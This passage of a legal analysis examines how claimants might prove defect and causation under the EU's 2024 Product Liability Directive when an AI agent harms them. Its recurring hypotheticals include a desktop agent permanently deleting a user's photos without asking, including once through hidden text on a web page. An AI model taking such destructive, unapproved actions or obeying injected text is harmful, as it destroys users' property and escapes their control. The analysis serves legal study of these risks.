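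The courts have extended the doctrine to negligence. In a 2005 judgment about a car's discarded turbocharger, the Federal Court of Justice required that the party be at fault both for losing the object and for losing its value as evidence. A vendor that deletes a trace on schedule before anyone complains will normally not be at fault for losing its value as evidence, because it had no reason to expect a dispute about that run. Once the customer has written that the agent erased her photos, the vendor should know that the trace matters. If it still deletes the trace on schedule, a court could ease her burden of proof or even reverse it.

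The German doctrine goes further than the Directive's presumption because it can help prove causation as well as defect. It would do both here if the court accepted the claimant's account that the trace would have shown a delete command without a request for approval. But the doctrine's effect is less certain because the judge has discretion. That discretion probably makes the doctrine easier to reconcile with EU law, since *Sanofi Pasteur* allowed case-by-case inferences even under the 1985 Directive.

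The doctrine does not normally cover records that nobody made, unless somebody had a duty to make them. German doctors have such a duty. If a patient's file does not mention a necessary treatment, the court presumes that the doctor did not give it. Judges have also created a related duty for manufacturers. In a 1988 case, a reusable lemonade bottle burst and badly injured a child. The Federal Court of Justice held that, before selling such bottles, the bottler had to check them and secure the findings. If the bottler had not done so, it could bear the burden of proving that the bottle was sound when it left the plant.

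A claimant could argue that a vendor has a duty comparable to the bottler's if it lets an agent erase files unattended. This would extend the duty considerably, because the bottler had to test its product before sale, not record how customers used it.

### How long firms keep traces

A trace may no longer exist when the customer complains, depending on the product and its settings. In 2025, the firms' documentation and privacy pages listed very different retention periods.

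| Product | What was kept | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface, on which other vendors build agents | Inputs and outputs, to detect abuse | Up to 30 days by default; not stored for customers approved for "zero data retention" |
| OpenAI's browser agent Operator | Chats and screenshots | Until the user deleted them, then up to 90 days |
| Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code | Session transcripts on the user's own computer | 30 days by default; the user could change this |
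| Anthropic's consumer accounts | Conversations on its servers | 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allowed training on them |
| Google's Gemini app | Conversations | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user switched off the activity record |

Firms change these periods often, so a claimant needs the terms that applied on the day of her loss. If the agent's transcript is stored on her own computer, the agent might also delete it when she asks it to free up disk space.

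Even a surviving trace may lack the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic's Claude 4 models also returned summaries of long reasoning in 2025. A vendor that builds an agent on such a model may never receive the full text.

OpenAI also offered customers with zero data retention an encrypted version of the reasoning, which they could store and send back with the next request. A vendor that stores this file cannot read it, because OpenAI holds the key, and OpenAI keeps no copy of the file. The claimant would learn nothing from the encrypted file. The presumption of defect would probably not arise, because the vendor never had the readable text at its disposal.

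A court can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve its chat logs. That duty ended in September 2025. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

### Limits under data protection law

The GDPR limits how long a vendor can keep traces in case somebody sues, because it allows firms to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. In *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in 2022, a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database and kept the copy for more than a year. The Court of Justice held that the provider could not keep the copy for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct errors. A trace may contain private letters and other people's medical details, so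 a vendor would find it hard to justify storing every trace for the ten years in which a product liability claim can generally arise.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period in days, and a firm may refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims. For risky actions, a vendor could keep a short record of the commands, file names and approvals, without the file contents, for longer than it keeps the full trace. A vendor would therefore be exaggerating if it claimed that data protection law forced it to delete everything after 30 days.

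The customer can also use the GDPR to stop a deletion. Article 18 lets her require a firm that no longer needs her data to keep it if she needs it for a legal claim. She should make this request in her first letter, as soon as possible after the loss. If the vendor deletes the trace anyway, the letter will help her show fault under the German doctrine.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the error

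Without a record of the agent's actions, an expert could rerun the agent on a copy of the disk, with the recovered photos restored to their original folders. But the agent may act differently this time, even if the same model version is still available.

Switching off random choice in a model's output does not guarantee that it will give the same answer twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers varied because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the calculations are rounded. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything that follows. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical,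 so developers could make runs more repeatable, though the model would run more slowly.

An agent's run has many steps, so small differences add up. If each step has a 98% chance of matching the original, a 40-step run has only about a 45% chance of matching throughout.

Reruns are better at showing that an agent has a dangerous tendency than at ruling one out. If the agent erases the photo folder in 30 of 100 runs, that is strong evidence that the original deletion was not a fluke. A vendor whose agent never does so in 1,000 runs has proved less than it may seem, because an agent that wrongly deletes files in one deletion task in 2,000 would still have about a 61% chance of passing that test.

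An expert who has the trace can do better by giving the model exactly the text it received just before the delete command and sampling that one step thousands of times. This keeps the earlier steps fixed. She can also add a request for approval to see whether it would have prevented the loss.

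## Breach of a safety rule as a ground for presuming a defect

A claimant who has no record of the agent's run may still obtain a presumption of defect under Article 10(2)(b) of the 2024 Directive if she shows that the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage she suffered.

If the law required desktop agents to ask before permanently deleting files, the woman who lost her photos would only have to show that hers did not ask. She would not need error rates or evidence about competing products. No such rule exists yet, and the laws that come closest mostly cover other products or start to apply later than the Directive.

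### The conditions for the presumption

*Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025) collects analyses of the reform. In one chapter, the law professor Martin Ebers applies Article 10(2)(b) to the EU's AI Act. He divides the provision into three conditions.

The rule must be binding and must concern the safety of the product itself. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems themselves. But the Act also regulates how people use AI, for instance by banning emotion recognition in workplaces, and Ebers thinks rules on use play no part in deciding whether a product is defective.

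The rule must also be meant to protect against the damage that occurred. In Ebers's view, this need only be one of its purposes. The AI Act's rules on training data, for example, are meant to prevent injury, which the 2024 Directive covers, as well as discrimination, which it does not. Purely formal breaches do not count. A missing CE mark, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, does not make the product more dangerous. Ebers also treats missing technical documentation as a formal breach, because its purpose is to let authorities inspect the product.

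This condition is a serious obstacle for someone who has lost photos, because EU safety rules mostly protect health. Ebers considers it unresolved whether the AI Act protects property at all. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lends some support to the view that it does, since recital 7 mentions risks to the health and safety of "persons or property". But the 2024 Directive lists data separately from property, so a vendor could argue that a rule protecting property does not protect files.

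Finally, the claimant must fully prove the breach, which is harder for some rules than for others. She can see whether an agent keeps a log, but she needs the vendor's files to show that the vendor never assessed the risk of deleting backups. Ebers points out that she can request these files under Article 9, since a disclosure order requires only a plausible claim. He adds that courts may not demand so much proof that a claim becomes practically impossible, because EU law requires national procedure to keep EU rights effective.

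### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems would help claimants. A provider has to manage risks, and the system must keep logs, allow human oversight and be sufficiently accurate, robust and secure. But few consumer agents are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure, and does not include tidying a private disk.

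An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. The 2026 amendment narrowed this category. According to its recital 7, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience, as most desktop agents are, have no safety function.

The agent in variant B is therefore not high-risk merely because it can switch off the heating and cause a burst pipe. If the vendor had sold it as frost protection, it would have a safety function. To be high-risk, it would still have to be part of a type of product that the AI Act lists and that requires an outside assessment before sale.

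Vendors can thus influence their duties by how they describe a product's purpose. In the opening chapter of the volume by Ebers and colleagues, Clemens Danda sees a tension with the 2024 Directive, under which foreseeable use matters as well as intended use. If a vendor sells an agent for general office work and an employer uses it to rank job applicants, the employer takes over the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act, because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. The employer would then be the one in breach, even if the vendor had foreseen this use.

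The duties also start late, on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amendment postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory structures were not ready. Nobody can therefore breach the duties for listed uses until almost a year after the 2024 Directive takes effect, or the duties for AI in regulated products until almost 20 months after it does.

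One prohibition in the AI Act already applies to general-purpose agents. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban on the second group works like a design requirement, unlike the rules on use that Ebers excludes. If an agent produced such an image of a teacher and she developed a medically recognised depression, she could argue that the agent did not comply with a rule meant to protect her from that harm.

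### What a missing log proves

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Ebers accepts a missing log as a ground for presuming a defect, in line with recital 46 of the 2024 Directive.

Causation remains difficult to establish, because a missing log does not directly cause harm such as deleted files or a wrong dose of insulin. Ebers explains that logging counts as a safety rule because logs let the provider and the deployer monitor a system and notice dangerous behaviour in time. On this reasoning, a log of earlier errors might have prevented the later accident, but the argument fails for the first accident of its kind.

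A court could instead presume the defect that the claimant alleged, as it could when a vendor withholds evidence. This reading seems better, because otherwise the example in recital 46 would rarely help anyone.

### Duties for general-purpose models

A consumer agent usually runs on a general-purpose model. The duties for such models have bound developers since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models launched before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026). If these duties count as product safety requirements, a claimant could use a breach of them against the developer of her agent's model.

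Most of the duties on model developers seem not to count as safety rules for this presumption. Every developer must document its model, inform the vendors that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties help authorities, vendors and authors, but they do not prescribe how safe the model must be.

The duties for the most capable models are closer to safety rules. Under Article 55, their developers must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Ebers treats the duty to run a risk management system for high-risk AI as highly relevant to product safety, even though that duty also applies to a firm's conduct. This weakens the objection that the Article 55 duties are not product safety requirements because they apply to the developer's conduct, while Article 10(2)(b)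 is about whether the product complies.

The stronger objection is that the duties are meant to prevent a different kind of damage. The Act defines systemic risks as those that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security. The deletion of a user's photo album is not such a risk, but a mass poisoning that a model helped to cause might be. A victim of the poisoning would still have to show that a breach by the developer made the product unsafe.

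Ebers does not discuss the duties for general-purpose models in his analysis of Article 10(2)(b), and no court has considered whether breaching them triggers the presumption of defect. Even if it does, a court would presume a defect only in the model, not in the agent as a whole.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act looks more useful for desktop agents. It sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, so it would cover an agent that a user installs on her computer. It may not cover an agent that runs entirely in the cloud, because the Act covers remote processing only as part of a product that needs that processing to function.

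Two requirements in its Annex I could matter a great deal:

- the product must protect stored data against manipulation or modification that the user has not authorised, and report corruption;
- it must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to them, and let the user opt out.

The first rule would apply to an agent that deletes photos because of hidden text on a web page, since a stranger has caused an unauthorised change to the user's data. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that deletes them by mistake. A vendor would argue that cybersecurity law is about attacks. The claimant could reply that EU law's definition of a cyber threat includes any event that could damage information systems or harm their users, even if no one intended it.

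The second requirement is the closest EU law comes to a duty to record what consumer agents do. A log of file changes would show which program deleted the photos and when, though perhaps not why the model chose them. Manufacturers have some leeway because the requirements apply only where their own risk assessment shows that they are relevant. A missing log is also not a breach if the user switched logging off.

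These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and they cover products launched earlier only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but a late report to an authority does not make the product less safe. In the hypothetical case, the agent came on the market in January 2027, so the woman cannot rely on the two requirements. If the vendor had launched the same agent a year later, she could at least have argued that it breached both.

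### Consumer products, machines and medical devices

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024 and requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products. It fills gaps left by more specific EU rules. Lawyers dispute whether it covers software sold without a device, because it defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software. It defines safety in terms of consumers' health and safety, so it would not help a claimant who lost photos. If the cold house in variant B had given an elderly resident hypothermia, she might have been able to rely on the Regulation.

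A claimant would gain little by relying on a general duty to be safe. To show a breach, she would have to show that the product is unsafe, which is almost what she would have to prove under Article 7 without any presumption. The presumption in Article 10(2)(b) helps most when the safety rule is specific.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has more specific rules. It requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy do not act beyond their defined task and movement space. If an AI-controlled robot mower leaves the lawn and injures a child next door, her parents can show the breach with a video. The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems in such machines to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. But it reserves these data for proving compliance to authorities, so a claimant may have to argue for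 access.

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex for products covered by their own sector's rules, to avoid overlaps (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Claimants injured by AI in machines will therefore have to rely mainly on machinery law.

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. It covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as an agent that adjusts an insulin pump. It does not cover a general desktop agent merely because a user asks it about symptoms.

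| Law | Binds from | Covers a consumer desktop agent? | Logging duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Normally not | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Normally not | The same |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Only the model inside it | Records of serious incidents, for the most capable models |
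| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027; reporting from 11 September 2026 | Yes, if installed on a device | Record of access to data and changes to them, with an opt-out |
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Disputed | None for individual runs |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No | Safety-related decisions, kept for one year |
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 | Only if intended for a medical purpose | No general duty |

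If an ordinary desktop agent launched in January 2027 deletes someone's photos, the owner has no realistic way to use any of these laws to obtain the presumption. Her chances are better if the agent was launched on or after 11 December 2027, but they will then depend on how courts read the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Technical standards and the Code of Practice

Many EU safety laws state only general aims and leave the details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate but does not give an error rate. A product that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law.

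Few standards for AI exist so far. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. That standard covers quality management in firms that provide AI systems, so a court will not be able to use it to decide whether an agent should have asked before deleting a folder.

Ebers thinks that breaching a more specific standard, once such standards exist, will probably not trigger Article 10(2)(b), because the article requires a "mandatory" rule and firms are generally free to meet the law's aims in another way. He does not rule out that the Court of Justice will decide otherwise, which held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

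In the meantime, he would treat breach of a standard as prima facie evidence of a defect. This is weaker than a presumption because, in German law, the defendant can defeat prima facie evidence by showing a serious possibility that things happened differently, but must disprove a presumed fact.

Following a standard does not prove that a product is safe either. Ebers notes that the public may be entitled to more safety if technology has advanced or if use has revealed new dangers. Both seem likely with agents, since attackers can develop a new form of prompt injection much faster than a committee can revise a standard.

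The Code of Practice for general-purpose models carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Developers sign it voluntarily, and the Commission presents it as a practical way to comply with the AI Act. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

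Parts of the Code also have little connection to any accident. Commitment 8 concerns who within a company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that developers must assign, including risk oversight and risk ownership. A developer that left one vacant would breach its commitment, but that would be weak evidence that the model was unsafe. Failing to run a particular safety test it had promised would be better evidence, and a court could consider it under Article 7 even though it triggers no presumption.

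### A defect or only a presumed one

The Directive contradicts itself about the effect of even a clear breach of a binding rule. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, so a breach is itself a defect. Under Article 10(2)(b), a breach shown by the claimant only leads the court to presume a defect. Wagner writes in his opinion for the German parliament that both cannot be true. The German bill copied both rules, which he finds understandable because choosing one would have been risky. He leaves the solution to the Court of Justice.

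Whether a breach is itself a defect or only a ground for presuming one matters when a vendor admits the breach but insists that its product was safe. Suppose an agent that doses insulin lacks a log that the law requires, but the vendor can prove that its dosing was flawless. That proof rebuts a presumption of defect, but if the breach is itself a defect, the vendor can argue only about causation.

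One way to reconcile the articles would be to separate rules that set a level of safety from rules that help people check it. A machine that leaves its permitted movement space lacks the safety that the law requires, so it would be defective under Article 7(1) without any presumption. A product without a log may still be safe, so a presumption is more suitable. Under this reading neither article is redundant, but the distinction does not appear in the text.

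A claimant could not avoid the question of protective purpose by relying on Article 7(1) alone. Wagner notes that courts applying that article must also consider what a rule is meant to protect against. Otherwise, a missing CE mark would make a product defective.

### Claims that follow a regulator's finding

A claimant could avoid much of the work of proving a breach if a regulator had already found one. Competition law allows this through follow-on claims. When the Commission has decided that companies formed a cartel, national courts may not contradict that decision, and customers who paid too much can rely on it when they sue. A final decision by a country's own competition authority also binds that country's courts, and Germany extends this rule to decisions from other member states.

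Ebers concludes that follow-on claims in the strict sense do not exist for AI under the 2024 Directive, because neither the Directive nor the AI Act makes an authority's finding binding in a later product liability case. The AI Act does allow national authorities to inspect systems, order corrections and have products withdrawn or recalled. In Germany, this is mainly the task of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator.

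Under the 2024 Directive, courts only have to take recalls and other safety interventions into account, and recital 34 rules out a presumption of defect based on an intervention alone. This caution is sensible because a vendor that expected every recall to count as an admission might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous version.

Ebers still thinks an intervention can serve as prima facie evidence, but the evidence would lose its force if the authority had overlooked important facts or the manufacturer had acted on mere suspicion. This distinction makes sense for agents, which vendors can switch off remotely within minutes. A vendor that disables file deletion for a weekend while it investigates three complaints is acting carefully without conceding that anything was wrong.

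An authority's report may be more useful to a claimant than its order. If the report describes tests in which an agent changed files without authorisation, she can submit it to prove the breach that Article 10(2)(b) requires. The presumption would then rest on the breach, not the authority's intervention, so recital 34 would not prevent it. The vendor could still challenge the tests. Ebers welcomes this looser kind of follow-on claim because it would save courts work and let them draw on the authorities' experience, but he expects its use to depend on whether judges are willing to consider such findings.

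Commission decisions about general-purpose models could have a stronger effect. The Court of Justice held in *Masterfoods* (2000) that national courts must not contradict the Commission's competition decisions, partly because member states have a general duty to cooperate loyally with the EU. A claimant could argue that the same duty applies to a decision that a developer breached the AI Act. But even a binding decision would establish only the breach. If it concerned a failure to guard against attacks on power grids, the owner of the deleted photos would still have to show that the breached duty was meant to protect her files.

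## Presumptions for cases too complex to prove

If the vendor obeys the disclosure order, its agent broke no specific safety rule, and the court does not regard the deletion of the photos as an obvious malfunction, none of the presumptions in Article 10(2) applies. The woman who lost her photos then has to prove the defect and the causal link herself. She may still have less to prove under Article 10(4) if the case is too complex for ordinary proof. Under Article 10(3), she does not have to prove causation if the product is defective and her damage is typical of the defect.

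Problems in proving the defect and its link with the damage accounted for 53% of rejected product liability claims, according to Commission figures cited in an October 2023 European Parliament committee report. About 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded.

### The steps of Article 10(4)

Under the wording adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if these conditions are met:

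1. Disclosure under Article 9 has not solved the problem.
2. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity".
3. She shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

Because of the disclosure condition, the claimant should request the vendor's evidence before she relies on Article 10(4). If she never requested the trace, she can hardly argue that it would not have helped.

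If the vendor never recorded the run, the presumption for withheld evidence does not arise. Article 10(4) may still apply, because the claimant has asked for all the evidence there is and still cannot find out why the agent erased her photos. The words "in particular" in that article suggest that complexity is only the main example of a difficulty that counts, which the claimant could point out if the vendor objects that a missing record is not the same as complexity.

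Recital 48 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) says courts should assess the difficulty of proof by considering how complex the product, the technology, the data and the causal link are. It names machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a paper on the burden of proof, notes that researchers had already identified this problem for both fault-based and defect-based claims.

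The claimant must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. She also does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. This is sensible, because a claimant who could explain all that would have little need for the rule. It might be enough for her to argue that the trace shows the model choosing the photo folder, that nothing in the trace explains the choice, and that an expert would have to study the model itself to find out more.

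However, machine learning does not make every case too difficult to prove. Suppose a typing error in the controlling software made the agent treat every folder as temporary. A programmer with the source code might find the error in an afternoon, and the complexity of the model would be irrelevant.

It is less clear whether the cost of proof counts as an excessive difficulty. If an expert report costs €8,000 and the claim is worth €1,500, proof is possible but not worth paying for. The factors in recital 48 concern complexity, not price. The claimant could reply that the report is expensive because the agent is complex, and that Article 10(4) requires the court to consider all the relevant circumstances. This argument seems fair, though a vendor would warn that it could make every small claim count as excessively difficult to prove.

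The claimant gets help only with what is excessively difficult for her to prove. If the trace clearly shows what the agent did but not whether it was unsafe, the court can lower the standard of proof for the defect and still require ordinary proof of causation.

In its notes in the Bundestag document, the German government describes Article 10(4) as a rule on the standard of proof, under which a probability replaces full proof, rather than as a true presumption. The claimant has to show the same thing either way, but the classification could affect how much the vendor has to prove in reply.

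### How the wording changed

The European Commission's original proposal, published in September 2022, required more of the claimant in some respects, while the parliamentary committee would have required much less. The final text adopted the committee's structure but not its threshold.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament's committee, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mentioned only in a recital | Difficulty must remain despite disclosure | Difficulty must remain despite disclosure |
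| Source of the difficulty | Technical or scientific complexity | Technical or scientific complexity | "In particular" such complexity |
| Product's role in the damage | Claimant must show that it contributed | Contribution must be possible | No separate requirement |
| Defect or causal link | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Evidence required | "Sufficiently relevant evidence" | "Relevant evidence" | Not specified |

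The return from "possible" to "likely" helps vendors. Any lost file could have disappeared because of a defect, so the committee's version would have given claimants a presumption on very little evidence. A court can infer from this history that a bare possibility is not enough.

The final text helps claimants by dropping the separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. Suppose the woman's computer had overwritten its log, so she could not show that the agent, rather than another program, deleted her photos. Under the 2022 proposal, she would have failed before the court considered what was likely. Under the final text, the agent's involvement is part of the causal link, so if proving it is excessively difficult, she need only show that it is likely.

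### Damage that is typical of a defect

Article 10(3) applies whether or not a case is complex. Under recital 47, courts should decide which damage is typical of a defect primarily from similar cases. Chambers' *Defective by Design*, an article for legal practitioners, takes this to mean that if earlier cases have shown that a type of defect typically causes a type of harm, claimants need not prove the link again.

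A court that looks only for earlier cases about a new kind of agent will find none, so much depends on how broadly it describes the defect. Few people may have lost photos because a language model misjudged a folder, but many have lost files because a program permanently deleted them without asking. The broader description seems right for the causal link, because failing to ask for approval has the same effect whether a model or a simple script issued the command.

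This is even clearer in Variant B. If the agent was defective because it could switch off the heating during a frost, a court can find that a burst pipe is typical damage without any earlier AI cases, because pipes burst in unheated houses long before software controlled the heating.

Some defects have no such history. An agent might note in March that its user wrote she was "done with pills", and cancel her prescription delivery in June because of that misleading note. If she falls ill, a court may find no comparable cases. But the word "primarily" in recital 47 should allow courts to use other evidence too, such as tests in which the same defect repeatedly led to the same kind of harm. The vendor's list of similar complaints, which the claimant can request under Article 9, would also be useful.

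The parliamentary committee wanted to go further and presume the causal link whenever the product came from the same production series as one already proven defective, but the final text leaves this out. The rule would have been hard to justify for agents. If one customer proved that a version of an agent erased photo folders, every other user of that version who lost a file could have relied on the presumption, including someone whose disk had worn out.

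A claimant may want to combine the two paragraphs by showing under Article 10(4) that a defect is likely, and then arguing under Article 10(3) that lost photos are typical of such a defect. The vendor could object that the defect is not "established", as it could when a defect is presumed because evidence was withheld. In Germany, the objection is somewhat stronger here, because the government's bill requires the defect to be certain before the court presumes causation, whereas in complex cases the court only proceeds on the basis that there is a defect. Even so, it would be odd for a court to accept the defect in one part of its judgment and doubt it in another.

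### What *Sanofi Pasteur* allowed

Under the 1985 Directive, a claimant without scientific proof had to rely on the kind of inference that the Court of Justice of the European Union permitted in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15). According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), a man was vaccinated between the end of 1998 and the middle of 1999, fell ill in August 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in November 2000. The Paris court of appeal dismissed the claim for lack of a scientific consensus.

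The Court of Justice held that such a claim could succeed. It pointed to the short interval before the illness, the absence of any personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of reported cases after such vaccinations. These facts could be enough if they made a defect the most plausible explanation and allowed the national court to reach that conclusion with a sufficiently high degree of probability. The Court reasoned that accepting only conclusive medical proof could make it "excessively difficult" to establish liability, and Article 10(4) now uses similar wording.

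An earlier judgment in the same dispute shows that evidence can support causation without establishing a defect. According to the advocate general's opinion in *N.W. v Sanofi Pasteur MSD*, a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, the Versailles court of appeal accepted a presumed causal link but found that the same facts did not prove the vaccine defective. France's highest civil court overturned that judgment. Claims over agents can raise the same problem. A log showing that the photos disappeared a minute after the woman's request is good evidence that the agent deleted them, but weak evidence of whether the agent was unsafe.

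Scholars disagree about the ruling. Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper, in *C-621/15*, accuse the Court of distorting scientific knowledge. Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska approve of the decision in their commentary and note that it leaves the standard of proof to national law.

The scientific objection is weaker for agents. Software is known to be capable of deleting photos, whereas in *Sanofi Pasteur* it was unknown whether the vaccine could cause multiple sclerosis at all. An expert can also test an agent by running it thousands of times, if the version still exists. The three kinds of evidence in that case have close equivalents here: the time of the deletion, a healthy disk with no other program running, and complaints from other users of the same version.

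### What "likely" means

Germany and Ireland show how far national standards of proof can differ. German judges must normally be fully convinced. In a 1970 case about a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, a daughter of the last Russian tsar, the Federal Court of Justice explained that the judge needs enough certainty to silence doubt for practical purposes, but not to exclude it altogether. No official percentage exists, but the standard is close to certainty.

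McCann FitzGerald's *The New Product Liability Directive* (2025) explains that a claimant in Ireland has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. She proves a defect by showing that it is more likely than not.

The Directive does not define "likely". According to recital 48, the usual standard of proof often calls for a high degree of probability, so "likely" must mean something less. It must also mean more than "possible", since that was rejected. "More likely than not" fits between the two and would be easy for courts to apply.

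A claimant could argue that "likely" sets a lower threshold than "probable". Article 11(1)(c) uses "probable" in a defence that lets a manufacturer avoid liability in some cases by proving that the defect probably did not exist at launch. But the 1985 Directive already used "probable" in the same defence, so the drafters may only have kept an old word.

She could also rely on the phrase "most plausible explanation" in *Sanofi Pasteur*. Suppose the chance is 0.4 that a defect caused the deletion, 0.35 that her own settings did and 0.25 that another program did. A defect is the most plausible single explanation, but there is a 0.6 chance that something else caused the deletion. The Court also required a sufficiently high degree of probability, so the phrase does not clearly support her.

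If "likely" means "more likely than not", the rule may add little in Ireland. McCann FitzGerald, an Irish law firm that acts for manufacturers of medicines and medical devices, argued in *Public consultation on EU Commission proposal for a new directive* (2023) that the 2022 proposal, read literally, required what claimants already had to prove, which left the purpose of the presumption unclear. The firm's *Irish Product Liability Update* (2023) makes the same point. The final text dropped some of the wording the firm criticised but kept "likely", so the objection still stands.

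The table tests it with illustrative figures, assuming that "likely" means a chance above 0.5, that German judges normally require about 0.95, and that courts consider the defect and the causal link separately.

| Rule | Chance of a defect is 0.56 | Defect and causal link each at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary proof | Defect not proved | Claim fails |
| Germany, Article 10(4) | Court presumes the defect | Claim succeeds unless the vendor rebuts it |
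| Ireland, ordinary proof | Defect proved | Claim succeeds |
| Ireland, Article 10(4) | Same result | Same result |

The objection is largely right about Ireland, but the legislators wanted the rule to help claimants in countries with a demanding standard of proof, and it can do that without changing much elsewhere. It would be a mistake to read "likely" as less than an even chance just to give the rule an effect in Ireland.

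The presumption may have some practical value even there. An Irish judge might otherwise dismiss a claim because no expert had explained how the model went wrong, and recital 48 makes such an explanation less important. The presumption would also decide the rare case where the evidence is evenly balanced after the vendor has replied.

McCann FitzGerald also warned that a lower standard could let doubtful scientific theories support a presumption. The concern is reasonable for medicines, where the parties may dispute whether the product can cause the illness at all. When an agent deletes files or switches off heating, the parties will more often dispute whether it should have done so.

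### An example with a partial trace

Suppose that, before any disclosure, a judge puts the chance that the agent was defective at 0.3, because people often lose files for other reasons. The vendor then discloses part of the trace. It shows the command that erased the photos but no check of what the folder contained, and the earlier steps are missing. Suppose also that such a fragment would appear in 90% of cases with a defect and in 30% of cases without one, for example where the user had told the agent to skip the check.

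Out of 100 similar cases, 30 would involve a defect, and 27 of those would produce this kind of fragment. Of the 70 cases without a defect, 21 would produce it too. The chance of a defect, given the fragment, is therefore:

27 / (27 + 21) = 0.56

This is enough for "likely" if that means more likely than not, but a German court applying the ordinary standard would reject the claim. To raise the probability above 0.95, the claimant would need four independent pieces of evidence of this strength, and two logs recording the same command would not count as two.

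The result also depends on the starting figure. If the judge had begun at 0.2, the same fragment would have raised the chance only to 0.43. The vendor will therefore argue for a lower starting figure because most users who lose files have made a mistake, and the claimant will argue for a higher one by pointing to complaints about the same version. Judges do not usually calculate this way, but they face the same question when they decide how much weight to give an incomplete record.

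### When both the defect and the causal link are uncertain

Article 10(4) allows the claimant to rely on likelihood for both the defect and the causal link, and the German government's notes confirm that she can combine the two.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the chance of a defect is 0.6. If there was a defect, the chance that it caused the loss is also 0.6. Each figure is enough for "likely", so the court presumes both. But the chance that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss is only:

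0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

In 100 such cases, a defect would have caused the loss in only 36, but the vendor would owe compensation in all 100 unless it rebutted the presumptions. If it rebutted none and each claimant had lost €1,500, it would pay €150,000, of which only €54,000 would be for losses caused by its defects.

A vendor could argue that the wording rules this out. A causal link between a defect and the damage can exist only if there is a defect, so the chance of such a link is 0.36, too low to count as likely. On this reading, the claimant would need an overall chance above 0.5, which means more than about 0.71 for each part if the two are equal.

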